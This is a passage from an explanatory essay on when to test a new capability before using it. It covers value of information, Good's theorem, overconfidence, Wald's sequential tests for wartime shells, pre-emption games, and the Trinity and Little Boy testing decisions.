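# Testing a new capability before using it: the cost of delay against the risk of error

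## The choice between acting, testing and holding off

An agent (in decision theory, any person, organisation or machine that makes choices) often does not know how reliable its new capability is. A drug company has a compound that should work, an army has a shell that should explode when it lands, and a computer program has a stored address that should still be correct. The agent can use the capability at once, test it first, or leave it unused. If it acts at once, it may do damage that a test would have prevented. If it tests first, people may come to harm while they wait. If it never acts, people continue to suffer whatever the capability would have relieved.

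Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, has for more than half a century approached this problem by comparing the expected loss from each option. The arithmetic is easy, but in practice the agent has to supply the probabilities itself, including the probability that its own capability is faulty. An overconfident agent will set that probability too low and skip a test it badly needed, even if its arithmetic is correct.

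A *test* is any step before acting that could show the capability or the plan to be faulty, such as firing a sample of shells or having a colleague check the calculation. *Holding off* means deciding not to act, which has its own drawbacks. The *cost of delay* is the harm or lost benefit that builds up while a test runs. An agent's *prior* is the probability it gives to something before seeing a test result, and its *posterior* is the probability it gives afterwards.

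### What a test is worth

The smallest version of the problem has one agent, one possible fault and one available test. Five numbers describe it:

- $p$, the probability that there is a fault, which is 0.1 in the example below;
- $L$, the loss if the agent acts and the fault is there;
- $h$, the cost of holding off, which is 10;
- $r$, the reliability of the test, meaning the probability that it gives the right answer, which is 0.9 whether or not there is a fault;
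- $c$, the cost of running the test, which is 1.

Acting when there is no fault causes no loss. The agent can measure losses in money, days of illness or deaths, as long as it uses the same unit for everything.

Take $L = 200$ to begin with. Acting straight away costs $0.1 \times 200 = 20$ on average and holding off costs 10, so an agent with no test to hand should hold off. Now add the test. Out of 100 cases it gives a pass in 82: 81 where there is no fault, and 1 where there is a fault and the test misses it. The other 18 cases produce an alarm, and 9 of those alarms are false. So a pass brings the probability of a fault down from 0.1 to about 0.012, while an alarm only brings it up to 0.5, even though the test is right nine times in ten. (Sound cases outnumber faulty ones by nine to one, which is just enough for the false alarms to be as common as the true ones.)

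The average cost of each option splits into a part that comes from the cases where the test passes and a part from the cases where it gives an alarm:

| Option | Cost from passes | Cost from alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Hold off | 8.2 | 1.8 | 10 |

If the agent chooses before the test, it has to pick a single row, and the lower row total is an expected cost of 10. Choosing after the test lets it take the lower entry in each column, by acting on a pass and holding off on an alarm, which reduces the expected cost to $2 + 1.8 = 3.8$. The difference, 6.2, is the *value of information*, which is how much the agent expects to gain by choosing after a test instead of now, before subtracting the cost of the test. This test costs 1, less than 6.2, so the agent should run it, for a total expected cost of 4.8.

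The idea took its modern form around 1960. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) wanted techniques that would let a business apply utility and subjective probability to ordinary sampling problems, and they treated the value of information as part of that work. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* followed in 1966. In the management literature, *A Criterion for Investing in Information* framed the same question as a choice between deciding on the information at hand and paying for a study first.

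All of the 6.2 comes from choosing a different action after a pass than after an alarm. If the same action has the lower expected loss after either result, the test is worth nothing, however much uncertainty it removes. Suppose an error causes a loss of only 15. Even after an alarm, acting has an expected loss of $0.5 \times 15 = 7.5$, which is less than the loss of 10 from holding off, so the agent acts whatever the test shows. If an error causes a loss of 1,000, the agent always holds off, because acting has an expected loss of about 12 even after a pass.

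The benefit of a test lies entirely in the cases where its result leads the agent not to act. Testing a shell, for example, does not change the shell, so it helps only if the agent then decides not to fire it. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a test is scored by how far it lowers the risk of the intended act, the score can never be positive. The posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, average to the prior: $0.82 \times 0.0122 + 0.18 \times 0.5 = 0.1$. If the agent is going to act regardless of the result, its average risk is therefore the same with or without the test, and the score is minus the cost of the test. A planner that tests only while the score is above zero would never run a test.

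### Free information and its conditions

The column-by-column argument holds for any number of options and results. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in a 1967 note, which Torsell (2024) reconstructs step by step in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Good was replying to a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had posed ten years earlier. A bettor can calculate the probability that a horse will win from the fact that the champion jockey is riding it, or from that fact and many others. On the view of probability that Ayer was attacking, both probabilities are correct relative to their evidence. Ayer asked why anyone would then prefer to base a bet on the second probability.

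Good's answer was that an agent who looks at more evidence can expect to choose better. Let the hypotheses be $H_i$, the available acts $A_j$, the utility of each act under each hypothesis $u_{ij}$, and the possible results of a test $E_k$. If the agent chooses now, its expected utility is

$$\max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij},$$

and if it runs the test first and then chooses, its expected utility is

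$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

The two lines differ only in the order of the maximum and the first sum. The second is at least as large as the first, because adding up the best entry in every column gives at least as much as adding up the best single row. They are equal only when one act is best whatever the result. Free information therefore never lowers expected utility, and raises it whenever the result might change what the agent does.

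Others saw this before Good. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in two unpublished pages in the 1920s, and Torsell finds a closely related idea in a 1931 paper by the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson. Leonard Savage proved a form of it in 1954.

The theorem depends on conditions that are easy to overlook, which Skyrms sets out in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is that the test must not change the world or the agent's options. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When asked whether he is sure it is dry, Costello says he is, because he lit it a little while ago. Many real capabilities are at least partly like the match, since a test may use up the only dose or the only chance at surprise.

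The agent must also be certain that it will update by conditionalization (adopting, as its new probabilities, its old ones conditional on the result) and then choose the best act given those new probabilities. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. He also imagines a compulsive loser who learns correctly and then picks the worst option. Neither has any reason to want the experiment. Ulysses had a similar problem. He expected the sirens' song to stop him believing that the rocks were dangerous, so he arranged not to hear it, and to be unable to act if he did.

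The third condition concerns the decision theory itself. Good worked within Savage's framework, which separates the state of the world from the act, and in which the agent does not treat its own act as evidence about the state. In the theory of Richard Jeffrey's *Logic of Decision* (1965), an act is worth more if doing it would be good news, and Skyrms uses Newcomb's problem to show that Good's theorem fails there. One box visibly holds \$1,000, and a second, opaque box holds \$1,000,000 only if a good predictor foresaw that the player would take that box alone. Before choosing, the player can look inside the opaque box for free. A follower of Jeffrey's theory reasons that she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and that taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so she turns down the free look. This is a problem for Jeffrey's theory more than for anyone testing a drug, but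 it shows that the value of knowledge depends on particular assumptions about choice.

If free information is always available and the agent can always delay a little longer, an agent that takes every free observation before choosing will never act. According to Skyrms, the theorem compares choosing now with choosing after a test, but an agent that tests endlessly never reaches the later choice. The agent has to evaluate the policy as a whole, including what it would lose by never deciding. One remedy he mentions is a time limit with a default choice at the end.

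### How the best choice changes with the stakes

Actual tests cost something, and then the answer depends on how much is at stake. The clearest statement of how it depends comes from Wang and colleagues, whose preprint of October 2026 concerns software agents that act on facts remembered from earlier sessions. Their example is a shipping address, sixty days old, which nothing has contradicted. An agent about to send routine printed papers there should just send them. An agent about to send something valuable should confirm the address first, and if it cannot confirm it, it should decline. The memory is identical in every case, so no score computed from the memory alone can give the right answer. (They also built the rule into a software gate and tried it in two simulated environments.)

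Wang and colleagues build on Howard and on the classical work on when to stop observing, and they claim no new theory of information. Their first proposition adds holding off as an explicit third option. It also shows that as the loss from error grows and everything else stays fixed, the best choice moves from acting to testing to holding off. The source is a preprint, but that matters little for this claim, since the proof is about a page of algebra and the numbers above are enough to check it.

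If the agent acts on a pass and holds off on an alarm, the three expected costs are

$$\text{act: } pL, \qquad \text{hold off: } h, \qquad \text{test: } c + p(1-r)L + \big[pr + (1-p)(1-r)\big]h.$$

In the example, the expected loss is $0.1L$ from acting, 10 from holding off, and $2.8 + 0.01L$ from testing, where $L$ is the loss from an error. Acting has the lowest expected loss when $L$ is below about 31, testing when $L$ is between about 31 and 720, and holding off without testing when $L$ is above 720.

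The upper boundary is less obvious than the lower one, because it means that past a certain point higher stakes call for less testing. This happens because the test misses one fault in ten. After a pass, the probability of a fault is still about 0.012, so once an error costs more than 820, the expected loss from going ahead exceeds the 10 that holding off costs, whatever the test result. Between 720 and 820, a pass would still change the decision, but the expected gain is smaller than the cost of the test. According to the same proposition, a perfect test stays worthwhile however high the stakes, provided that it costs less than $(1-p)h$, which is 9 in the example.

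The boundaries move a good deal with the quality and the price of the test:

| Reliability of the test | Cost of the test | Act if an error costs less than | Hold off if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 31 | 720 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 64 | 420 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 87 | 120 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 21 | 7,920 |
| 1 | 1 | 20 | no limit |

A test only slightly better than a coin toss is worth running in a narrow range of cases. Raising its reliability from 90 to 99 per cent hardly moves the lower boundary of that range but multiplies the upper one by eleven. Someone who wants to use a capability when an error would be very harmful therefore gains far more from a more reliable test than from a quicker one.

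The advice to hold off also assumes that only one test is available. When an error means a loss of 1,000, a single pass is not enough to justify acting, so a single test is worthless. Suppose that the agent can run the test twice and that the errors of the two runs are independent. Two passes reduce the probability of a fault to about 0.0014 and the expected loss from acting to about 1.4, so the agent should act. If it runs the second test only after a pass on the first, its total expected loss is about 5.5, against 10 for holding off. Two tests can therefore be worth running together even when neither is worth running alone, and a rule that values tests one at a time will overlook such pairs, as Wang and colleagues point out. This result depends on the errors being independent. If both runs miss the same faults, the second pass adds almost no evidence. *Sequential tests* address how many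 observations to make by having the agent decide after each one whether to continue.

### Putting delay into the cost of the test

The cost $c$ includes the inspector's fee and any suffering people endure while the test runs. Counting that suffering puts a firm limit on how long a test can take.

In the example the value of information is zero while an error costs less than 20. It rises to a peak where an error costs 100, because there acting and holding off are equally bad and the agent has most to gain from finding out. Then it falls back, reaching zero again at 820. The height of the peak is

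$$(1-p)(2r-1)h = 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 10 = 7.2.$$

If the test costs 7.2 or more, including the cost of delay, it is not worth running, whatever an error would cost. The agent should then act if an error costs less than 100 and hold off if it costs more.

$L$ does not appear in that formula because the agent can also avoid the error by holding off. Even a terrible error therefore does not justify waiting any length of time for a test. At most, the test can prevent the harm of holding off when there is no fault, so how slow a test the agent can tolerate depends on how much harm holding off does.

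Suppose the capability would do good for 100 days, at an even 0.1 a day, which gives the 10 lost by holding off. Running the test takes away 1, plus 0.1 for each day it lasts. Then no test longer than 62 days can be worth it. This calculation slightly undervalues testing, because when the test gives an alarm and the agent holds off, it counts the harm of the waiting period twice, once as delay and once within the 10. Counting delay only when the agent goes on to act raises the limit to about 75 days. Either way, a test can be worth running even if it takes well over half of the useful period, provided that it is this reliable and the stakes are near the value where it helps most. Away from that value the limit falls quickly. At a loss of 700 the test is worth only 1.2, and subtracting the 1 for running it leaves room for about two days of delay.

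The model leaves out the chance that an agent might learn something by waiting, without running a test. Economists call the value of that chance *quasi-option value*. It matters most when the act is irreversible, meaning that nobody can undo its main effects without unacceptable losses.

### An agent that thinks faults are rare

Good's theorem and the three expected costs all use the agent's own probabilities, which may be inaccurate. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. *Overconfidence* is assigning a higher probability to being right than one's record supports. For example, an agent is overconfident if it believes that capabilities of this kind turn out faulty one time in a hundred when the true figure is one in ten.

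The overconfident agent estimates that acting now costs $0.01L$ and testing costs $2.08 + 0.001L$, so it acts without a test as long as an error costs less than about 231. A well-calibrated agent would start testing at 31. At a loss of 200, the overconfident agent expects acting to cost 2 and testing to cost 2.28, so it acts. The real figures are 20 and 4.8, and holding off would have cost 10, so the agent has chosen the worst of its three options while believing it the best. It reasoned correctly from its prior, declining the test because it valued the test at 0.72 and the test cost 1. With the right prior, it would have found that testing beat acting by more than 15.

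Besides testing too little, the overconfident agent sometimes tests when it should hold off. When the loss from an error is between 231 and 720, it tests and responds to the result as a calibrated agent would, so its mistaken belief does no harm. Above 720 it should hold off, but it keeps testing until the loss from an error reaches 7,920, and it acts whenever the test passes. At a loss of 5,000, this policy loses about 53 on average, compared with 10 for holding off. The test misses one fault in ten, and the agent wrongly treats a pass as good enough for stakes of that size.

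An agent can also overestimate the risk. One that puts the probability of a fault at 0.5 will hold off whenever the loss from an error exceeds 80. If that loss is 200, the agent loses 10 by holding off when it could have lost 4.8. The excess is about a third of the overconfident agent's at the same stakes, because needless holding off never loses more than $h$, while acting untested can incur the full loss from an error. This is a much weaker argument for caution when $h$ is itself large, as with a treatment for a disease that is killing people now.

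A rule that forces the agent to test can fail completely if the agent remains free to interpret the result. Suppose the test is compulsory, an error costs 100, and the test gives an alarm. A calibrated agent would now put the probability of a fault at 0.5 and hold off. The overconfident agent raises its estimate from 0.01 to only about 0.083. Its expected loss from acting is then 8.3, still below the 10 for holding off, so it acts. Its true expected cost is 11, one more than without the test, because it bears the cost of testing but ignores the alarm. In this example, the same happens whenever an error costs between 20 and 120, so in that range a compulsory test helps only if the agent must also stop when the alarm sounds.

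## Ammunition tests in 1943: how much testing is enough

So far the agent has chosen whether to run a test of fixed length. Most real tests consist of small parts, and the agent can look at the results after each one. During the Second World War, a statistician would tell the US Navy to compare two shell designs by firing a set number of pairs, perhaps 1,000, and recording which design did better in each. The Navy could call design A superior if it won more than 53 per cent of the pairs, and design B superior if A won less than 47 per cent. Any result in between was inconclusive.

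QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* reproduces a passage about wartime ammunition tests from the economist's memoirs. In 1943 Friedman joined the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, a wartime unit whose director of research was W. Allen Wallis. Captain Garret Schuyler of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance had complained to Wallis that the tests could be wasteful, because a seasoned ordnance officer would often see after a few hundred rounds that the new design was plainly worse, or plainly better than anyone had hoped. Schuyler wanted a rule, written in advance, for when to stop.

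Wallis saw that even an ordinary fixed-length test wastes rounds. If six failures in 50 rounds are enough to reject a shell, and the sixth failure comes at round 30, the last 20 rounds cannot change the result. He suspected that a test designed from the start to stop early might do even better. He and Friedman made some progress on the problem. Friedman was fairly confident that they could solve it themselves, but Wallis doubted it, and during a walk down Morningside Drive they decided to hand it to a stronger mathematician. Wallis described the walk in a 1950 letter, which Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) quotes at length.

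The mathematician, Abraham Wald, was unenthusiastic when they met. He telephoned the next day to say that the idea made sense but he expected such tests to be less powerful than existing ones. A day later he called again to say he had found tests of this kind that were more powerful and could tell them how to make them. Inspectors had used a crude version of the idea since 1929, taking a small sample from each batch of goods and a second sample only in borderline cases. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the wartime research authorities thought Wald's results useful enough to keep from the enemy for a time. He published the theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

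### The likelihood ratio and its two bounds

Suppose that a new type of shell is either good, which means that 5 per cent of rounds fail, or bad, which means that 20 per cent fail. After each round the tester works out how much better the results so far fit "bad" than "good":

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{results so far} \mid \text{bad})}{P(\text{results so far} \mid \text{good})}.$$

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the results so far if 20% of the shells are duds, divided by their probability if 5% are. It starts at 1. A failure multiplies it by $0.20/0.05 = 4$, and a success multiplies it by $0.80/0.95$, or about 0.84. In Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, the tester compares the ratio with an upper bound $A$ and a lower bound $B$ after every round. The tester rejects the shells once the ratio reaches $A$, accepts them once it falls to $B$, and otherwise fires another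 round.

The bounds come from two error rates that the tester chooses: $\alpha$, the probability of rejecting good shells, and $\beta$, the probability of accepting bad ones. In *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) Wald left both to the investigator, who knows which risks he can afford. To see how the bounds follow, take every sequence of results that ends in rejection. Each is at least $A$ times as probable with bad shells as with good ones, because that is what reaching the bound means. Adding up all these sequences gives $1-\beta$ for bad shells and $\alpha$ for good ones, so $1-\beta$ is at least $A\alpha$. The same argument for acceptance shows that $\beta$ is at most $B(1-\alpha)$. Wald turned these two limits into his working rule:

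$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

Nothing in the formulas refers to shells, or to how long the test will last. With 5 per cent for each error, $A$ is 19 and $B$ is 1/19. Two failures in a row take the ratio to 16, which is not enough, and a third takes it to 64, so the tester rejects the shells after three straight failures. Acceptance takes 18 straight successes. Since one failure cancels about eight successes, each failure postpones acceptance by about nine rounds:

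| Failures so far | Accept on reaching round | Reject if the latest failure came by round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | never |
| 1 | 27 | never |
| 2 | 36 | never |
| 3 | 45 | 10 |
| 4 | 54 | 19 |
| 5 | 63 | 28 |

Wald also had a formula for the average length of the test. Each round adds a step to the logarithm of the ratio, which falls by an average of 0.094 a round when the shells are good. The lower bound is 2.94 below the start, but 5 per cent of tests end at the wrong bound, so the average net fall is 2.65. Dividing this by 0.094 gives an average length of about 28 rounds. With bad shells, the logarithm rises by an average of 0.140 a round, and the average length is about 19 rounds. A fixed-length test with the same error rates needs about 46 rounds by the usual normal approximation, and 50 by an exact count.

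The averages of 28 and 19 are slightly too low, because the formula assumes that the ratio stops exactly at a bound. It usually overshoots, as when the third failure takes it to 64. Working through all the possible sequences gives averages of about 31 rounds for good shells and 23 for bad ones. The overshoot also makes errors rarer than the tester asked for, at about 3.2 and 4.5 per cent. The gap between the formula and the actual average can be larger with other data. In a simulation in QuantEcon's *Bayesian versus Frequentist Decision Rules*, where single observations could be very strong evidence, Wald's formula gave an average of 3.4 observations, but the test took an average of 6.0.

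Bringing the bounds closer together shortens the test but leads to more errors. QuantEcon tried this on a pair of hypotheses that were hard to tell apart. With Wald's bounds, the test took 11.1 observations on average, and the two types of error occurred 3.3 and 7.0 per cent of the time. Dividing the upper bound by five and multiplying the lower one by five cut the average to 3.4 observations but raised the error rates to 12.0 and 30.4 per cent.

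Schuyler's officer was right that the trial could stop early, but he would have needed Wald's bounds to do it safely. In the 50-round test, six failures, or 12 per cent, condemn the shells. If he stopped and rejected the shells as soon as the running failure rate passed 12 per cent, a single failure in the first eight rounds would be enough, and with good shells that happens about a third of the time. Wojton and colleagues list repeated checking without correction among the common hazards of sequential testing.

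### No other test is shorter on average

Wald had conjectured that no test was more efficient than his sequential probability ratio test, and in 1948 he and Wolfowitz proved it. Any other test whose two error rates are no higher needs at least as many observations on average, both when the first hypothesis is true and when the second is. A rival test therefore can't need fewer observations on good shells, even if it uses more on bad ones.

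The theorem applies only when the tester is deciding between two fully specified hypotheses, here failure rates of exactly 5 and exactly 20 per cent, and the observations are independent draws from the same source. It does not cover a true failure rate of about 11 per cent, where the effects of successes and failures on the ratio roughly cancel and the test averages about 44 rounds.

It also concerns only the average. Four failures, if spread widely enough, postpone acceptance to round 54, beyond the end of the fixed test, and the rule sets no maximum number of rounds. A US military handbook that recommends Wald's test for checking reliability therefore tells planners to budget for the longest test they will allow, not the expected one.

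### From error rates to costs

Wald's tester picks 5 per cent and the bounds follow, but why 5 per cent? In 1949 the economist Kenneth Arrow and the statisticians David Blackwell and M. A. Girshick showed how to derive the bounds from what errors and observations cost. Let $p$ now be the agent's current probability that the shells are bad. Suppose that either error costs 100 and that one more round costs $c$, including the cost of delay. (Rejecting bad shells costs nothing here, whereas in the earlier example holding off always cost 10.) The lowest expected loss from this point on is

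$$J(p) = \min\{\,100p,\;\; 100(1-p),\;\; c + E[J(p')]\,\}.$$

The three entries are the expected losses from accepting now, rejecting now, and firing another round and then choosing optimally, where $p'$ is the probability after that round. Because $J$ appears on both sides, the agent works backwards. It finds the best choice when no more rounds are available, then when one is, then two, until extra rounds make no difference.

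The solution is a pair of cut-off probabilities. When $p$ is close to 0 or 1, deciding now costs almost nothing while another round still costs $c$, so the agent stops. Between the cut-offs it keeps testing. This is Wald's test again, because the odds that the shells are bad are always the starting odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, and a cut-off on one is a cut-off on the other. Solving the equation for these shells shows how the range shrinks as rounds become more expensive:

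| Cost of one round | Keep testing while the probability of bad shells is between |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% and 99% |
| 1 | 14% and 84% |
| 2 | 25% and 69% |
| 5 | 40% and 53% |
| 7.5 or more | no range: decide at once |

The last row is easy to check. One round helps most when the agent puts the probability at 50 per cent, and even then it lowers the expected loss by only 7.5, from 50 to 42.5. If a round costs more than 7.5, the agent should not fire any, however unsure it is. QuantEcon's simulation showed the same tendency. When the cost of each observation doubled, the agent took fewer observations and was wrong more often.

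The second row includes rounds that are worth firing together but not singly, like the pair of tests in the earlier example. At 15 per cent, one round cannot change the decision, because even after a failure the probability that the shells are bad is only about 41 per cent. But a failure would lead the agent to fire more rounds, which could change the decision.

QuantEcon compared fixed-length tests with sequential rules, which can stop after any observation, and assigned a loss of 100 to either error and 1.25 to each observation. The best fixed-length test took 8 observations and had an expected loss of 18.33. The best sequential rule took 7.5 observations on average and had an expected loss of about 12.3. Subtracting the loss from observations shows that nearly all of the gain was in accuracy, since the error rate fell from about 8 per cent to just under 3. A sequential rule stops early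 when the evidence is clear, so it can take more observations when the evidence is mixed without raising the average.

When the bounds are derived from costs, the decision again depends on the agent's prior, which may be overconfident. Suppose that a round costs 1 and that 30 per cent of new shell types turn out bad, but the agent believes that only 10 per cent do. That is below the 14 per cent cut-off, so it accepts the shells without firing a round, at a true expected loss of 30. With the right prior it would have tested, at an expected loss of about 23. The danger is a prior so wrong that the agent never tests. A small error matters much less, since QuantEcon found that the expected loss is nearly flat around the correct prior.

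Wald's original version does not have this weakness. Its error rates hold whatever the tester believes beforehand, so a confident tester fires as many rounds as a doubtful one. This sometimes wastes shells that everyone had good reason to trust. That waste seems acceptable for an organisation that doubts its own calibration.

### When the assumptions fail

Independence is probably the assumption that fails most often. Suppose that all 18 successful rounds come from one crate, and that shells from the same crate always behave alike. The 18 successes then provide no more evidence than one, and firing more shells from that crate would add none. An agent that started with a 50 per cent probability that the shells are bad should lower it to about 46 per cent. If it uses the standard calculation, it lowers the probability to 4 per cent and accepts the shells.

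In the model, the cost of a round is also known and constant. Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki showed in *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015) that fixed bounds are best for an agent that knows how far apart the two options are and loses a constant amount per unit of time. If the agent must also learn the size of the difference, the bounds should narrow over time. After a long test with balanced results, the agent can infer that the options are nearly equal, so a wrong choice would do little harm and there is little reason to continue. A deadline also narrows the bounds, even when the loss per unit of time is constant.

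Fudenberg and colleagues also proved that if there is no restriction on how the cost of time varies, every stopping rule is optimal for some pattern of costs. This makes hasty testing hard to criticise, because an agent that stopped too soon can always describe a cost of delay that would have justified stopping, and a critic then has to dispute that cost.

A test may also do harm, since a faulty shell can burst in the gun. When this can happen, the expected harm from firing another round rises with $p$, so the agent should give up on doubtful shells sooner. Doctors face the same problem when deciding when to stop a clinical trial early, because a bad treatment can harm the patients in the trial.

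In Wald's model, neither acceptance nor rejection can be reversed. *Decision Making under Costly Sequential Information Acquisition* (Xu, Zariphopoulou and Zhang, 2025) models a buyer who chooses between a familiar product and a new one, and can return the new one for a fee. The buyer investigates less beforehand when returns are possible, and decides earlier when the fee is low. If the fee is high, the buyer leans towards the familiar product. Being able to reverse a decision therefore replaces some testing, but only if whatever goes wrong before the reversal is tolerable.

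The US defence department, where the method began, now uses it less than it could because of practical obstacles. Wojton and colleagues report that test plans fix the number of rounds and the resources long before the first shot. The next trial can also begin before the last one has been scored, and the parties may disagree about whether a trial was a failure.

### When a rival may act first

The Navy could take its time testing a shell without another buyer acting first, but a company testing a new technology may have a rival that does. The simplest way to account for a rival is to add the expected loss to the cost of each round. Suppose a round costs 1, the agent loses 20 if a rival acts while it is still undecided, and the chance of this is 5 per cent a round. Another round then costs about 2, and the range in which testing continues shrinks from 14–84 per cent to roughly 25–69 per cent.

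That calculation treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, but the rival is making the same calculation. Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, calls this a strategic Wald problem. Two players each choose between a safe action, which yields nothing, and a risky one, which yields a gain only if the technology works. Whoever takes the risky action first gets more. Before acting, each can pay for investigation that may prove that the technology works or that it does not. Proof of failure arrives faster than proof of success, so a player who has found nothing grows more optimistic. Neither player can see what the other has found or done.

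A player alone would follow cut-offs like those above. With two players, what happens depends on how optimistic they are at the start:

- If they are pessimistic, each decides at random whether to drop out or to investigate. There can also be an outcome in which one drops out at once and the other, now free of competition, investigates.
- If they are less pessimistic, both investigate for a while. As time passes without bad news, each thinks it more likely that the other is about to act, and from some point on each stops at random and takes the risky action without proof.
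- If they are fairly optimistic, there is an equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone) in which nobody investigates at all. Each chooses at random between the safe action and the risky one, immediately.

The last of these equilibria exists even when investigation is free. Good's theorem about free information does not apply, because investigating takes time, and the rival may take the first-mover's prize in the meantime.

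Early in the contest, a player who expects its rival to investigate for longer has less to fear from delay, so it is willing to investigate for longer too. In a related model that Bai discusses, the players can see each other take the risky action, but one may drop out unseen. A player about to go first therefore investigates further, in case the other has already found a fatal flaw and quit. Bai's players cannot see whether anyone has acted, so they have a stronger motive to act first and tend to test less.

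## Nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1954: what was tested and what was only calculated

The ordnance officers of 1943 could always fire another shell. Two years later, the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, which designed the first atomic bombs, had very little nuclear material, and each full test would use up a bomb's worth. Its scientists had two designs and exploded a bomb of one design in the desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. Three weeks later, an American aircraft dropped a bomb of the other design on Hiroshima, although that design had never been exploded.

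An atomic bomb depends on a *chain reaction*, in which each nucleus that splits releases neutrons that split others. The reaction grows only when enough uranium or plutonium is close together. In the uranium bomb, Little Boy, a gun fired one piece of uranium into another. In the plutonium bomb, Fat Man, ordinary explosives on all sides squeezed a ball of plutonium until it was dense enough for the reaction to grow, a method called *implosion*.

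### Two designs and one full test

The laboratory had hoped to use a gun design for both uranium and plutonium, because it seemed simpler and far more certain to work than anything else. Carr (2021), in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, traces the need for Trinity to the failure of that plan. In the spring of 1944 the physicist Emilio Segrè found signs that plutonium-240, an isotope present in the bomb material, splits spontaneously and releases neutrons. A gun brings its two pieces together slowly compared with the speed of fission, so the reaction would start before the pieces had fully met, and the bomb would fizzle (US Department of Energy, *Gun-Type Design*). Segrè's results were firm by July, which left implosion as the only way to use plutonium.

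Implosion needed dozens of detonators to fire at the same instant and thousands of pounds of precisely shaped explosive to push evenly from every side. Hundreds of experiments made the scientists more confident, but most of them still wanted a full test. Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist who directed Trinity, gave two reasons, which Carr quotes. One was the "enormous step" from theory and partial experiments to a working bomb. The other was that a dud over enemy territory would lose the advantage of surprise and might give the enemy plutonium it could recover. *The Road to Trinity* (Whitacre 2020) describes the scientists as fairly confident in the design, but not confident enough to drop a large part of the world's plutonium on that basis.

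General Leslie Groves, who commanded the wartime bomb programme, recalled that nobody ever considered testing the gun-type bomb (quoted in *At no time was there any idea of testing the gun-type bomb*). There was only enough uranium for one such weapon, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs*. The Department of Energy adds that physicists took Trinity's success as a sign that the simpler design would work too. If Groves remembered correctly, this can't have been the original reason for not testing it, because the decision came before Trinity. For the gun-type bomb, Trinity could also confirm only the physics that the two designs shared, which did not include the gun mechanism.

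Let $p$ again be the probability of a fault, $L$ the loss if the agent acts and the fault is there, and $h$ the cost of holding off. Bainbridge's worry about a dud applied to both bombs, because an enemy could recover uranium as well as plutonium. The difference lay in $p$ and in the cost of a full test:

| | Plutonium implosion bomb | Uranium gun bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a dud | Disputed; at least one physicist reportedly bet on a yield of zero | Very low, in the laboratory's view |
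| Loss from a dud | Surprise, and plutonium in enemy hands | Surprise, and uranium in enemy hands |
| Material that a full test uses up | About 6 kilograms of plutonium, with more on the way | The only bomb's worth of uranium |
| Choice | Test, then use | Use without a full test |

More plutonium arrived soon enough for a second implosion bomb to fall on Nagasaki 24 days after Trinity. There was only enough uranium for one bomb, so a full test of that bomb could be worthwhile only for the sake of later ones. Even a perfect test is worth at most $(1-p)h$, the loss from holding off that it can spare the agent. But if the test destroys the only bomb, the agent bears all of $h$ whatever the result, at least until there is enough uranium for another.

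The real choice was therefore between using the gun bomb and holding off. Using it has the lower expected loss when $pL$ is less than $h$. If the probability of a dud was 1 in 1,000, a dud had to be more than 1,000 times as bad as leaving the bomb unused before holding off made sense. (These are losses as the planners would have counted them. For the people of Hiroshima and Nagasaki the harm came from bombs that worked, and the calculation leaves them out.)

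### Partial tests

According to Carr, the laboratory tested each component of Little Boy, and experiments on how much uranium a chain reaction needs showed that the design was reliable. In the "Dragon" experiments, physicists dropped a slug of enriched uranium through a nearly critical assembly of the same material. For a fraction of a second a chain reaction grew on its own, then died away as the slug fell clear. This demonstrated the reaction without using up the uranium.

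Partial tests also helped with implosion, although they brought their own problems. In May 1945 the Trinity team rehearsed by blowing up about 100 tons of TNT. A stray electrical signal set it off a quarter of a second early and they lost data, but this revealed a fault in the testing equipment that they could then fix. They also had a 214-ton steel vessel, called Jumbo, built to surround the bomb and contain the plutonium if the conventional explosives went off without a nuclear explosion. Jumbo would have greatly reduced the loss from a failed test, but they did not use it.

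Two days before Trinity, the physicist Edward Creutz exploded a full-size copy of the bomb without its plutonium. The first results indicated that Trinity would fail. Whitacre recounts that Hans Bethe, the head of the theory division, then found that his colleagues had miscalculated the results. A less careful laboratory might have postponed the test because of this false alarm. People naturally recheck a calculation when they dislike the answer, so a mistake that wrongly predicted success might have been more likely to go unnoticed.

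### When a full test would be the catastrophe

Edward Teller, another physicist on the project, reportedly did calculations suggesting that the heat of an atomic bomb might start runaway fusion (the joining of light nuclei, which releases energy) in the atmosphere, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He took the problem to Bethe and others. They could not safely settle the question by setting off a bomb, because if Teller was right, the first test would burn the whole atmosphere.

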